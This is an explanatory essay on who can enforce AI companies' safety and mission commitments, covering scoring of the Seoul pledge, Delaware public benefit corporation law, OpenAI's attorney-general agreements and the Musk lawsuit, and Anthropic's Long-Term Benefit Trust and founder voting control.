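Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, at 67% each. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest score, at 34%. This is odd, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that has one has good reason to publish it.

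A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This matters most for security, where a careful company might say little about its defences in order to protect them. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public cannot check the security commitment, but much weaker evidence that companies neglected it.

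High scores need the same caution. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but several earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

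The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have tested its models before 2023 and continued. The seven original signers averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues think the gap reflects how well the early signers' business practices already matched the commitments. Size might also explain it, because the early signers were mostly the largest developers, with more staff to write public reports and more people asking for them. Early signers might also have taken the pledge more seriously.

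The scorers' rate of agreement is probably the most useful figure for judging the wording. Two researchers marked every company separately and gave the same mark in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, but two people tossing coins would have agreed about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and the rest to differences in how much detail companies publish. A company accused of breaking a commitment will usually be able to dispute it, since even two people who had studied the commitments closely disagreed in about a quarter of cases about whether a company had kept them.

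Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as success, and suggest that signers could report on their actions six months after signing. The Paris Call, written more than a year later, includes neither.

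## Who can sue when a benefit corporation neglects its stated purpose?

Usually only a benefit corporation's shareholders can sue, and they have little chance of winning if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. The people its purpose is meant to benefit have no right of their own to sue unless state law allows the company to grant them one and it does.

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal charter commits it to some benefit for people other than its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both benefit corporations. A purpose in a charter filed with a state creates a legal duty for the directors, whereas nobody can enforce the OpenAI Charter or the Seoul pledge on the published words alone.

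### The rule for ordinary companies

The classified-ads website Craigslist offers most of its service for free, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way even after their deaths. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had started a competing site. In 2008 the two men, who controlled the board, adopted a "poison pill", a plan that penalised eBay for buying more shares and kept it from selling its stake as a single block. They argued that an owner like eBay would abandon Craigslist's public-service mission to make more money.

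A judge struck the plan down in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The judge admired the founders' wish to serve communities, but held that they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

This duty is looser than it sounds, because courts rarely check whether a decision helped shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome and acted in good faith. The judge in *eBay* applied a stricter test to the poison pill because directors can use one to entrench themselves. The judge noted that under the ordinary rule, the court would not question directors' rational belief that higher wages or a gift to charity would eventually benefit shareholders.

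Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, goes further and argues that ordinary companies have no enforceable duty to enrich their shareholders. On this reading, Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they openly disowned that aim. Joo's best example is Occidental Petroleum, whose board decided to build a $50 million museum for its chief executive's art collection and pledged another $35 million for running costs. Shareholders sued, and the Delaware courts held that the business judgment rule protected the decision, without requiring proof that the museum would benefit the company. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, gives the duty to shareholders more weight, but Joo points out that even he describes a breach as something a director "admits" or "confesses" to.

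An ordinary AI company could therefore delay a dangerous model if its directors believed that caution would protect the company's long-term value. The decision would be harder to defend legally if they announced that they were sacrificing that value to protect the public.

The same rule stops a shareholder from forcing an ordinary board to consider outsiders' interests. James McRitchie, who owned Meta shares, argued that most investors hold shares across the whole market, so Meta's directors harmed them by pursuing profits in ways that damaged the wider economy. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, and that regulation is a better tool than company law for addressing harm to outsiders. Directors still breach their duty of loyalty if they break the law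 for profit. Laster added that a company can take on different duties through its charter, and gave the public benefit corporation as an example.

### A duty to balance

Delaware introduced its version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provides that the board "shall" run the company in a manner that balances three things:

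- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct;
- the specific public benefit, or benefits, named in the charter.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that directors "can and must balance" these interests. "Can" matters because directors of an ordinary company have a duty to promote shareholder value, and the PBC statute loosens that duty, much as the words "may pause" in a contract loosen a duty to deliver. "Must" adds less than one might expect, because the statute doesn't rank the three interests or set a minimum for any of them, so a board can balance them and still heavily favor profit.

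Suppose Brackwater becomes a PBC whose stated benefit is the safe development of AI. Tests show that its new model gives novices serious help with a pathogen. The directors read the results, question the safety team and the finance chief, and spend a day discussing the interests of the public, the customers and the investors. They then vote to release the model with filters that should stop most misuse, because waiting a year would cost $3 billion. They have balanced the three interests, as they would have if they had voted to wait. An investor would face the same obstacles in court whether suing over the release or over the $3 billion lost by waiting.

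The main obstacle is section 365(b), under which a director satisfies their duties to the shareholders and the company if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as, in effect, a business judgment rule written into the statute. Directors of a PBC therefore get much the same deference when they weigh the public benefit as ordinary directors do when they pursue profit.

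Under Section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. They owe their balancing duty to the company and its shareholders, who therefore hold the matching claim, in Hohfeld's terms. If someone used Brackwater's model to attack a town, the town could not sue the directors for failing to balance its interests, though it might have another claim, such as negligence.

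Directors who own a lot of stock can still count as disinterested. Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would also create one in an ordinary company. A director with $500 million of Brackwater shares could vote for the release and keep section 365(b)'s protection.

The same subsection limits damages. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless the charter says otherwise or there was a conflict of interest, failing to balance the required interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose. Directors who never considered the public benefit could therefore owe no damages.

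Section 366 contains a firmer duty. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. A shareholder can easily tell whether the statement is late. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, just as signers of the Seoul pledge choose their own thresholds, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement.

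### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Many shareholders own too few shares to sue. Under section 367, the plaintiffs in a case about balancing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

If Brackwater is unlisted and worth $1 trillion, with all its shares worth the same, a 2% stake is worth $20 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares would need 1,999 colleagues with equal holdings to sue. Once Brackwater lists its shares, the requirement drops to $2 million, or 0.0002% of the company, and the employee can sue alone. The $2 million alternative lowers the requirement for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

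A big investment fund might hold 2% of an unlisted Brackwater, but that stake would be worth $20 billion, and the fund would lose a lot of money if a court held back the company's main product. A small shareholder in a listed company, by contrast, would have little to gain from winning. Many of these cases would be derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. If Brackwater recovered $1 billion from its directors, the plaintiff's $2 million stake would represent $2,000 of it.

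Section 367 also leaves in place the other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the alleged wrong occurred. A campaigner who disliked Brackwater's release decision could not buy $2 million of shares the next day and bring a derivative suit over it.

Delaware's legislature amended these provisions in 2020 and had not changed them again by August 2026. Section 367 was headed "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). It now applies to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a shareholder cannot avoid the ownership test by presenting the claim as personal.

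The rules for amending the purpose have also changed. The heading of section 363 used to refer to the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the section now contains only a rule about mergers with nonprofits. A PBC can therefore drop its public benefit the way it makes other charter changes, normally with a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares. The shareholders, who are the only outsiders able to enforce the purpose, can thus vote to remove it if the board agrees.

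### The first court decision

According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, for thirteen years no court gave direct guidance on the duties of public benefit corporation directors. The first decision to do so, in July 2026, concerned shareholders who wanted a better financial deal and did not accuse the company of neglecting its mission.

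MPower Financing lends money to international students at American universities. In January 2025, it had less than the $17 million in cash that its loans required it to hold. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered emergency financing. In return, they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares, giving them almost 85% of the company. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021.

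MPower's board asked a committee of three independent directors to consider the offer, and the committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser. Shareholders who owned more than half of the stock objected and demanded a vote, which the chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and shareholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued.

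In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case before trial. The shareholders had relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision under which directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance three interests. A court might still ask whether they balanced those interests reasonably, which is a stricter test than the business judgment rule. Cook did not decide whether that test applies, because section 365(b) protected the committee.

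The shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they alleged only that its adviser had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Cook replied that this allegation concerned only one of the three interests, and that a plaintiff has to address all three. The remaining condition in section 365(b), that no sensible person would approve the decision, is close to the legal test for wasting a company's assets. For a transaction to count as waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever" for what it gave, but MPower got its financing.

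The most important part of the ruling for a neglected mission concerns the shareholders' claim that the committee had not balanced anything, since no record showed that it had. Cook rejected the claim because it appeared in a brief but not in the original complaint, and because no facts supported it. The shareholders had a legal right to inspect the company's books but had not used it. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence that the directors failed to balance, and a lack of evidence that they did is not enough.

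Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by proving that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests. But according to the opinion, section 365(c) could defeat even that argument if the plaintiff wants damages and the directors had no conflict of interest.

The law firm Gibson Dunn calls the decision the most extensive judicial treatment so far of the provisions that protect PBC directors. But Cook did not have to decide whether, or how well, MPower's committee had balanced the interests. No Delaware court appears to have weighed evidence and decided whether a PBC's board neglected its public benefit.

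The lack of cases is not surprising, because the people who care most about the benefit cannot sue, and most of those who can bought their shares to make money. Section 365(b) also allows a judge to dismiss a weak case before the directors have to give evidence, and even a plaintiff who won might recover no damages. The lack of cases therefore does not suggest that PBCs have kept their promises, since cases would be about as rare if they had not.

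The MPower deal also shows a gap in section 367, which counts shares on the day a lawsuit begins. Full conversion of the debt would have cut the other shareholders' combined stake from 74.5% to 15%. A shareholder who owned 9% before the conversion would have owned about 1.8% after it, too little to bring a claim about balancing. A board could in principle approve a deal that prevents its critics from suing on this ground unless they do so before the deal takes effect.

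### The model act in other states

*Social Enterprise Innovation* (Murray, 2014) explains that most states with benefit corporations, other than Delaware, based their laws on a model act by the lawyer Bill Clark. B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies as socially responsible, promoted the act to legislatures. Under the act, directors "shall consider" the interests of workers, customers and others, and the company's ability to achieve its public benefit. Like Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing", this wording requires some thought but no particular result.

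Under the model act, a plaintiff can enforce these duties only through a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model* reproduces the clause. The table compares it with Delaware's rules and California's version, *Section 14623* of the California Corporations Code.

| | Delaware | Model act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of directors | Balance three interests | Consider other groups and the public benefit | As in the model act |
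| Who may sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth in a listed company | The company; holders of 2% of a class of shares; holders of 5% of a parent company | The company; any shareholder; any director; holders of 5% of a parent; anyone else named in the articles or bylaws |
| When a shareholder's 2% counts | On the day the lawsuit begins | At the time of the alleged failure | No minimum |
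| Damages | A charter can exclude them for directors without a conflict | None from the company; none from directors unless the charter allows them | None from the company or its directors for failing to create a public benefit |
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, using an outside standard | Every year, using an outside standard |

The model act's timing rule closes the gap in Delaware's, because a shareholder who owned 9% when the board approved a deal could still sue after the deal shrank that stake. Versions of the act differ on whether an individual director can sue. The text that Prince reproduces does not allow it, but Joo lists directors among the possible plaintiffs. Directors can sue in California and under the Code of the District of Columbia. This could be useful, since a director who lost a vote on safety would know what the board had discussed.

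Massachusetts follows the general pattern. The Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* makes such a proceeding the only way to enforce the duties and bars damages from the company. A plaintiff would therefore mainly be seeking an order that the company act differently, which a judge would find hard to write if the purpose were as broad as "general public benefit".

The clothing company Patagonia, for example, lists a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment" among the public benefits in its California charter. In June 2024, according to Joo, it gave ninety customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. The workers could not bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. Joo thinks that even shareholders could not have proved a violation, because the purpose is so vague.

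### Charters that would bind more tightly

Companies can choose to fix part of this weakness. California lets a company name additional plaintiffs in its articles or bylaws, so Brackwater could give its outside tester or a safety charity the right to sue. A Delaware PBC can write into its charter that a failure to balance competing interests may count as bad faith, which would reopen the possibility of damages. It can also require itself to publish its shareholder statement every year and to use an outside standard.

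Laster explains in *McRitchie* that a narrow purpose clause in a Delaware charter can deny a company the power to act outside its stated purpose, and that a plaintiff could then ask a court to declare forbidden acts void. Laster gives the example of a company limited to businesses that don't profit at the expense of the wider economy.

Brackwater could presumably use the same method to deny itself the power to release any model that an outside tester has found to do X. This would give legal force to the trigger in its third draft, "we must pause if an outside tester reports X". Directors can weigh a public benefit against profit, but they could not weigh this prohibition the same way, because they would have no power to approve the release. Somebody with standing would still have to sue to enforce the clause. The board and shareholders could still amend it, but only by a formal vote, which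 is harder than editing a web page.

A company's status as a public benefit corporation is weak evidence of how strictly it must pursue its purpose, because two companies with the same stated benefit could owe very different duties, depending on what else they put in their charters.

### Effects without lawsuits

Michael Dorff, a law professor who wrote a book on the subject, thinks that benefit-corporation statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Dorff thinks they help companies that already want to behave well to examine themselves and keep to their aims. Joo, who quotes Dorff, agrees but is less optimistic. A public promise in a formal document could lead customers, staff and investors to put pressure on a company. Having to write a report can also alert managers to problems they had missed, or make them fix something they would be embarrassed to disclose.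 Rumpl, a small blanket maker, found that B Lab's certification questionnaire gave it "a clear roadmap to improvement".

But reports and certificates can hide bad conduct. Joo notes that the model act doesn't require anyone to audit a report and has no penalty for an inaccurate one. A company can meet the act's requirement for an outside standard with B Lab's certification, which takes 80 out of 200 points, with no minimum in any category. Nespresso was certified in 2022, although critics said its coffee farmers earned "poverty incomes".

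The decision in the MPower case may slightly change what boards do. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC directors to inform themselves about each of the three interests and to record in their minutes that they did so. Some boards will treat this as paperwork, but others may have a discussion they would otherwise have skipped. Shareholders who inspect the books will be able to check the minutes.

The benefit corporation form probably helps most when directors want to be cautious and their investors object, because it protects a board that gives up some profit for the sake of its mission. It does much less to restrain directors who prefer the profit. *To B or not to B* (2017) proposes to change this by giving shareholders and some outsiders more power to enforce directors' duties than the model act does. This would make a company's commitment to its purpose more credible, but it would also expose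 careful boards to more lawsuits, including from people who thought the boards had been too cautious.

There is little direct evidence on whether becoming a benefit corporation changes how a company behaves. Patagonia made its most specific promise, to give 1% of its revenue to environmental groups, in 1985, and became a benefit corporation only in 2012. Joo also cites a study of older statutes that merely allow directors to consider workers, customers and communities. Companies in states with these laws gave shareholders less priority but gave no more attention to anyone else, which suggests that freeing directors from one duty does not make them take up another. But those laws cover every company in a state, whereas a benefit corporation chooses its status. If benefit corporations behave better than other companies, it will be hard to tell whether the form improved them or better companies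 chose it.

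## Who can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their missions?

Two state attorneys general can take OpenAI to court over its mission because a charity controls the company. No official has equivalent power over Anthropic. Its mission depends mostly on a private trust that elects most of its board, and on seven founders who will keep just over half the votes on most shareholder decisions after the company goes public.

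Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their shareholders face the usual obstacles to suing when a company neglects its public purpose. The companies differ in what they have added to that legal structure.

### How a charity came to control a PBC

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and moved all the staff and nearly all the intellectual property into it. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

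In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth $130 billion. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through this stake. Class N shares let the foundation's board appoint and remove the company's directors.

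Each attorney general attached conditions. Jennings's appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Bonta's in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must:

- give the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit;
- have the PBC's directors consider only that mission in safety and security matters;
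- keep the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit, with a chair who does not sit on the PBC's board;
- supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs;
- within a year, have at least one director besides the committee's chair who serves only on the nonprofit's board;
- publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year;
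- give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

The second duty differs most from ordinary PBC law. When Brackwater's directors released a risky model because waiting would cost $3 billion, the law allowed them to consider that loss. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' losses in decisions about safety or security.

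Directors could still decide to release the model. A director might sincerely believe that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of a careless rival, and both are arguments about the mission. The rule only excludes one reason for the release, and an outsider would find it hard to prove which reason moved a director. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly how it decides which issues count as "safety and security".

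Some of the conditions are less demanding. One is that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy.

The OpenAI Charter, which promises to stop competing with a careful rival, gains some legal support here. In California, OpenAI agreed that the PBC would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. Jennings's office announced that the PBC would use those principles. Taking the Charter down would clearly breach the California agreement. If OpenAI kept it up but refused to help a rival, an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that each clause in a document of principles binds OpenAI, and that the rival met the Charter's undefined conditions.

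### A committee that may halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive's decision that a dangerous model has good enough safeguards. It has authority under paragraph 11 of the California memorandum to require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions.

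This language is permissive for the committee, which may halt a release but is not obliged to by any test result. If the committee does order a halt, the PBC is obliged to comply. Hohfeld would call the committee's authority a power. It is a stronger safeguard than "we may pause" in a company's own framework, because the people who hold it owe their duty to the mission and are not the executives who want to ship the product. A committee that ignored an obvious danger might breach that duty, though not paragraph 11 itself.

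The memorandum is less explicit about training. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and halting training could count as a mitigation measure, but the text explicitly mentions only halting release.

People disagree about whether the committee is independent enough to use its power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came out the following May, in court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI-policy groups that opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and met no pushback.

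That is evidence against the strongest version of Weissman's claim. It would be stronger evidence if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed and for how long, or whether OpenAI's executives had wanted to release them sooner. Executives may accept a committee's decisions without pushback because they respect it or because it asks for little.

The campaigners have other grounds for doubt. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who sat on just the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The committee's members are all part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that it had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though its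 committee can block the company's main product.

### Why an attorney general can sue

The beneficiary of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charitable trust's beneficiaries are a large and shifting public, and if all of them could sue, the charity might spend its money defending lawsuits. The law has therefore traditionally given the public's claim to an official. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means, in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice, "all of humanity". Attorney General Jennings has this role because a nonprofit sits above the company, since a PBC's stated benefit does not give the public such a claim.

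One of Attorney General Bonta's two ways to enforce OpenAI's duties is the memorandum. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under it and that neither side could end it without the other's written consent. In Hohfeld's terms, Bonta holds a claim, and OpenAI has given up the power to release itself from the agreement. None of the safety frameworks or joint pledges has either provision.

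Bonta can also act under charity law. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even by a nonprofit incorporated elsewhere. In the memorandum, he "expressly reserves all rights", and his agreement not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him.

Jennings can rely on her role as the beneficiaries' representative and on the conditions of her Statement of No Objection, the document in which she let the deal proceed. OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant changes in governance. Her office announced the conditions without naming a court or a penalty for breaking them, so the Californian document seems easier to enforce in court.

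Neither official can veto every important decision. For example, the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control of the company. Bonta would get 21 days' notice, could hire experts at the foundation's expense, and could ask a court to stop the board on the ground that it was betraying the charity's purpose, but he would have to win that case. Several of OpenAI's other promises last only as long as the foundation holds the shares.

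Some of the duties would also be much easier to enforce than others. A judge can easily establish that OpenAI has missed a report deadline or left a board seat unfilled. But an attorney general would need emails, minutes or a witness to show that directors thought about profit in a safety decision. The memorandum sets no fine, so the usual remedy would presumably be an order to comply.

The attorneys general also have discretion over whether to sue, and a citizen who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission generally cannot force them to. As elected officials, they have other concerns too, and the memorandum's opening clauses include several praising the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general authorise somebody else to bring a charitable-trust case, but the attorney general can choose not to.

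In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain assessed each of OpenAI's concessions. It judged the company compliant on several, including the nonprofit's control, the shared mission and the committee's power to halt releases. It rated others "presumed compliant" because almost nothing about them is public. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to supply resources, and the independence of the PBC's directors. Two duties, the annual report and the second nonprofit-only director, were due within weeks. The campaign is critical of OpenAI, but not reflexively so. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

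### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He co-founded the nonprofit and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017, while his co-founders were discussing a for-profit arm, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment" to keep it a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

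At least one of OpenAI's founders saw the difference between enthusiasm and commitment. In November, Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because if they became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. He accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, of helping them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

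**Standing.** OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026). In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt* that others could sue if they had a "special interest" in the trust. The court had in mind people such as trustees, who are few and responsible for the charity's affairs. It still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public.

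Whether donors could sue was a harder question. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, excluded a trust's creator from the list of people who could sue, but the 2012 edition included the creator. California's courts had already moved toward the newer rule. In 2005 an appeal court let a foundation sue over UCLA's failure to appoint a qualified surgeon to a chair in heart and chest surgery that the foundation had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule and held that Musk could sue, both as the trust's creator and because he had a special interest in it.

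OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own the money as soon as the donor pays it in. The judge held that this did not matter, because Musk had advised the sponsors to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that a contrary rule would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

This is the most useful part of the case for anyone who wants to hold an AI charity to its commitments, but it has limits. Gonzalez Rogers is a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so California's courts need not follow her. Also, a gift for a charity's "general purposes" does not create a trust. A donor who gave OpenAI $50 in 2016 because they liked the idea of it would probably have no case, but one who gave on the stated condition that it remain a nonprofit might.

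Musk said he donated on the conditions that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said his gifts were unconditional. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued and called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026, she left the question for trial. The question also affects standing because, as Fortune (2025) explained, Musk had nothing to enforce if his donations created no trust.

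**Timing.** Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He filed in August 2024, so he needed to show that he could not have known before August 2021. OpenAI could point to several earlier dates: Musk had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled", Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and OpenAI had announced the subsidiary publicly in 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit, so he understood only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

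The trial took three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026 and covered the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as her own and dismissed the claims.

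Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, and The Decoder (2026) reported that he called the verdict a technicality. His chances look poor, because appeal courts rarely disturb findings of fact, and the date on which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers also said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Michigan Public, 2026) and expected him to have difficulty (Fortune, 2026).

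OpenAI therefore won without any court deciding whether it had made a charitable promise or broken one. The finding about what Musk knew, and when, does not settle whether an attorney general could sue, but it shows a weakness in relying on donors to enforce the mission. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years, and a donor who waits to see whether a small step leads to a large one may miss the deadline to sue.

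Donors can also have their own motives. By the time of the trial, Musk ran xAI, a competitor, and OpenAI had prepared to argue that his efforts to hire away its staff gave him "unclean hands". The jury did not reach that question either. One argument for leaving enforcement to public officials is that an attorney general does not compete with the organisation. The opposing argument, which helped persuade the court in *Holt*, is that one public office cannot realistically watch every charity.

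### The trust above Anthropic's board

Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no charitable donors, and attorneys general have no authority under charity law to supervise it. Its substitute for this oversight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023. The trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but let it elect a majority of the seven-person board. Trustees, who have recently included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

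This power is broader than that of OpenAI's safety committee, but less direct. The LTBT cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. If the trustees think a release was reckless, they can choose different directors, who would then have to change the company's course. By then, the model may have been on sale for months. OpenAI's directors must also set shareholders' interests aside on safety, whereas the directors the trust elects must still balance those interests against others, like the directors of any other PBC.

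The LTBT is more independent, though. Its trustees are outside the company and own no shares in it, whereas most of the people who oversee OpenAI for the nonprofit also run the PBC. The ideal arrangement would probably give trustees like Anthropic's the power that OpenAI's overseers have to stop a particular release.

The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. It also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by saying that the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. But the trust is supposed to counterbalance the shareholders' financial interests, and the failsafe lets them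 remove that check if enough of them agree.

The public cannot sue Anthropic's trustees. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, wrote in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. But neither is likely to sue if the trustees are too timid to use their powers, which is the case that matters most. The company acts through a board that the trustees mostly elected, and large shareholders are more likely to object that the trustees push too hard for caution. An attorney general might argue that the trust is charitable and therefore subject to state oversight. However, Anthropic gave the trust the purpose of ensuring that the company balances the public's interests with its shareholders' financial interests, and protecting investors' returns is not a charitable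 purpose.

### The founders' vote, and what a listing would change

Anthropic first announced a confidential draft filing to go public, with no price or number of shares, and then published its share-offering documents on October 26, 2026. Fortune reported that month that the seven co-founders will jointly own a company holding a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects. Their control ends if that company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

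Removing the public benefit from Anthropic's charter would normally take both a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, as "almost everything" suggests, they could block a change that investors wanted or supply the majority themselves. To pass a change, they would ordinarily also need the support of at least some of the directors chosen by the LTBT, who make up a majority of the board. If the founders' share also counts in votes on the failsafe, they should be able to block any use of it that requires more than half of all votes.

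That protects the mission well against impatient investors. If Anthropic paused for a year and its share price halved, public shareholders could complain and sell, but they could not replace the board. The same arrangement offers no protection if the founders and the trust's directors both favour a release that outsiders think reckless, because public shareholders who wanted more caution could not replace the board either.

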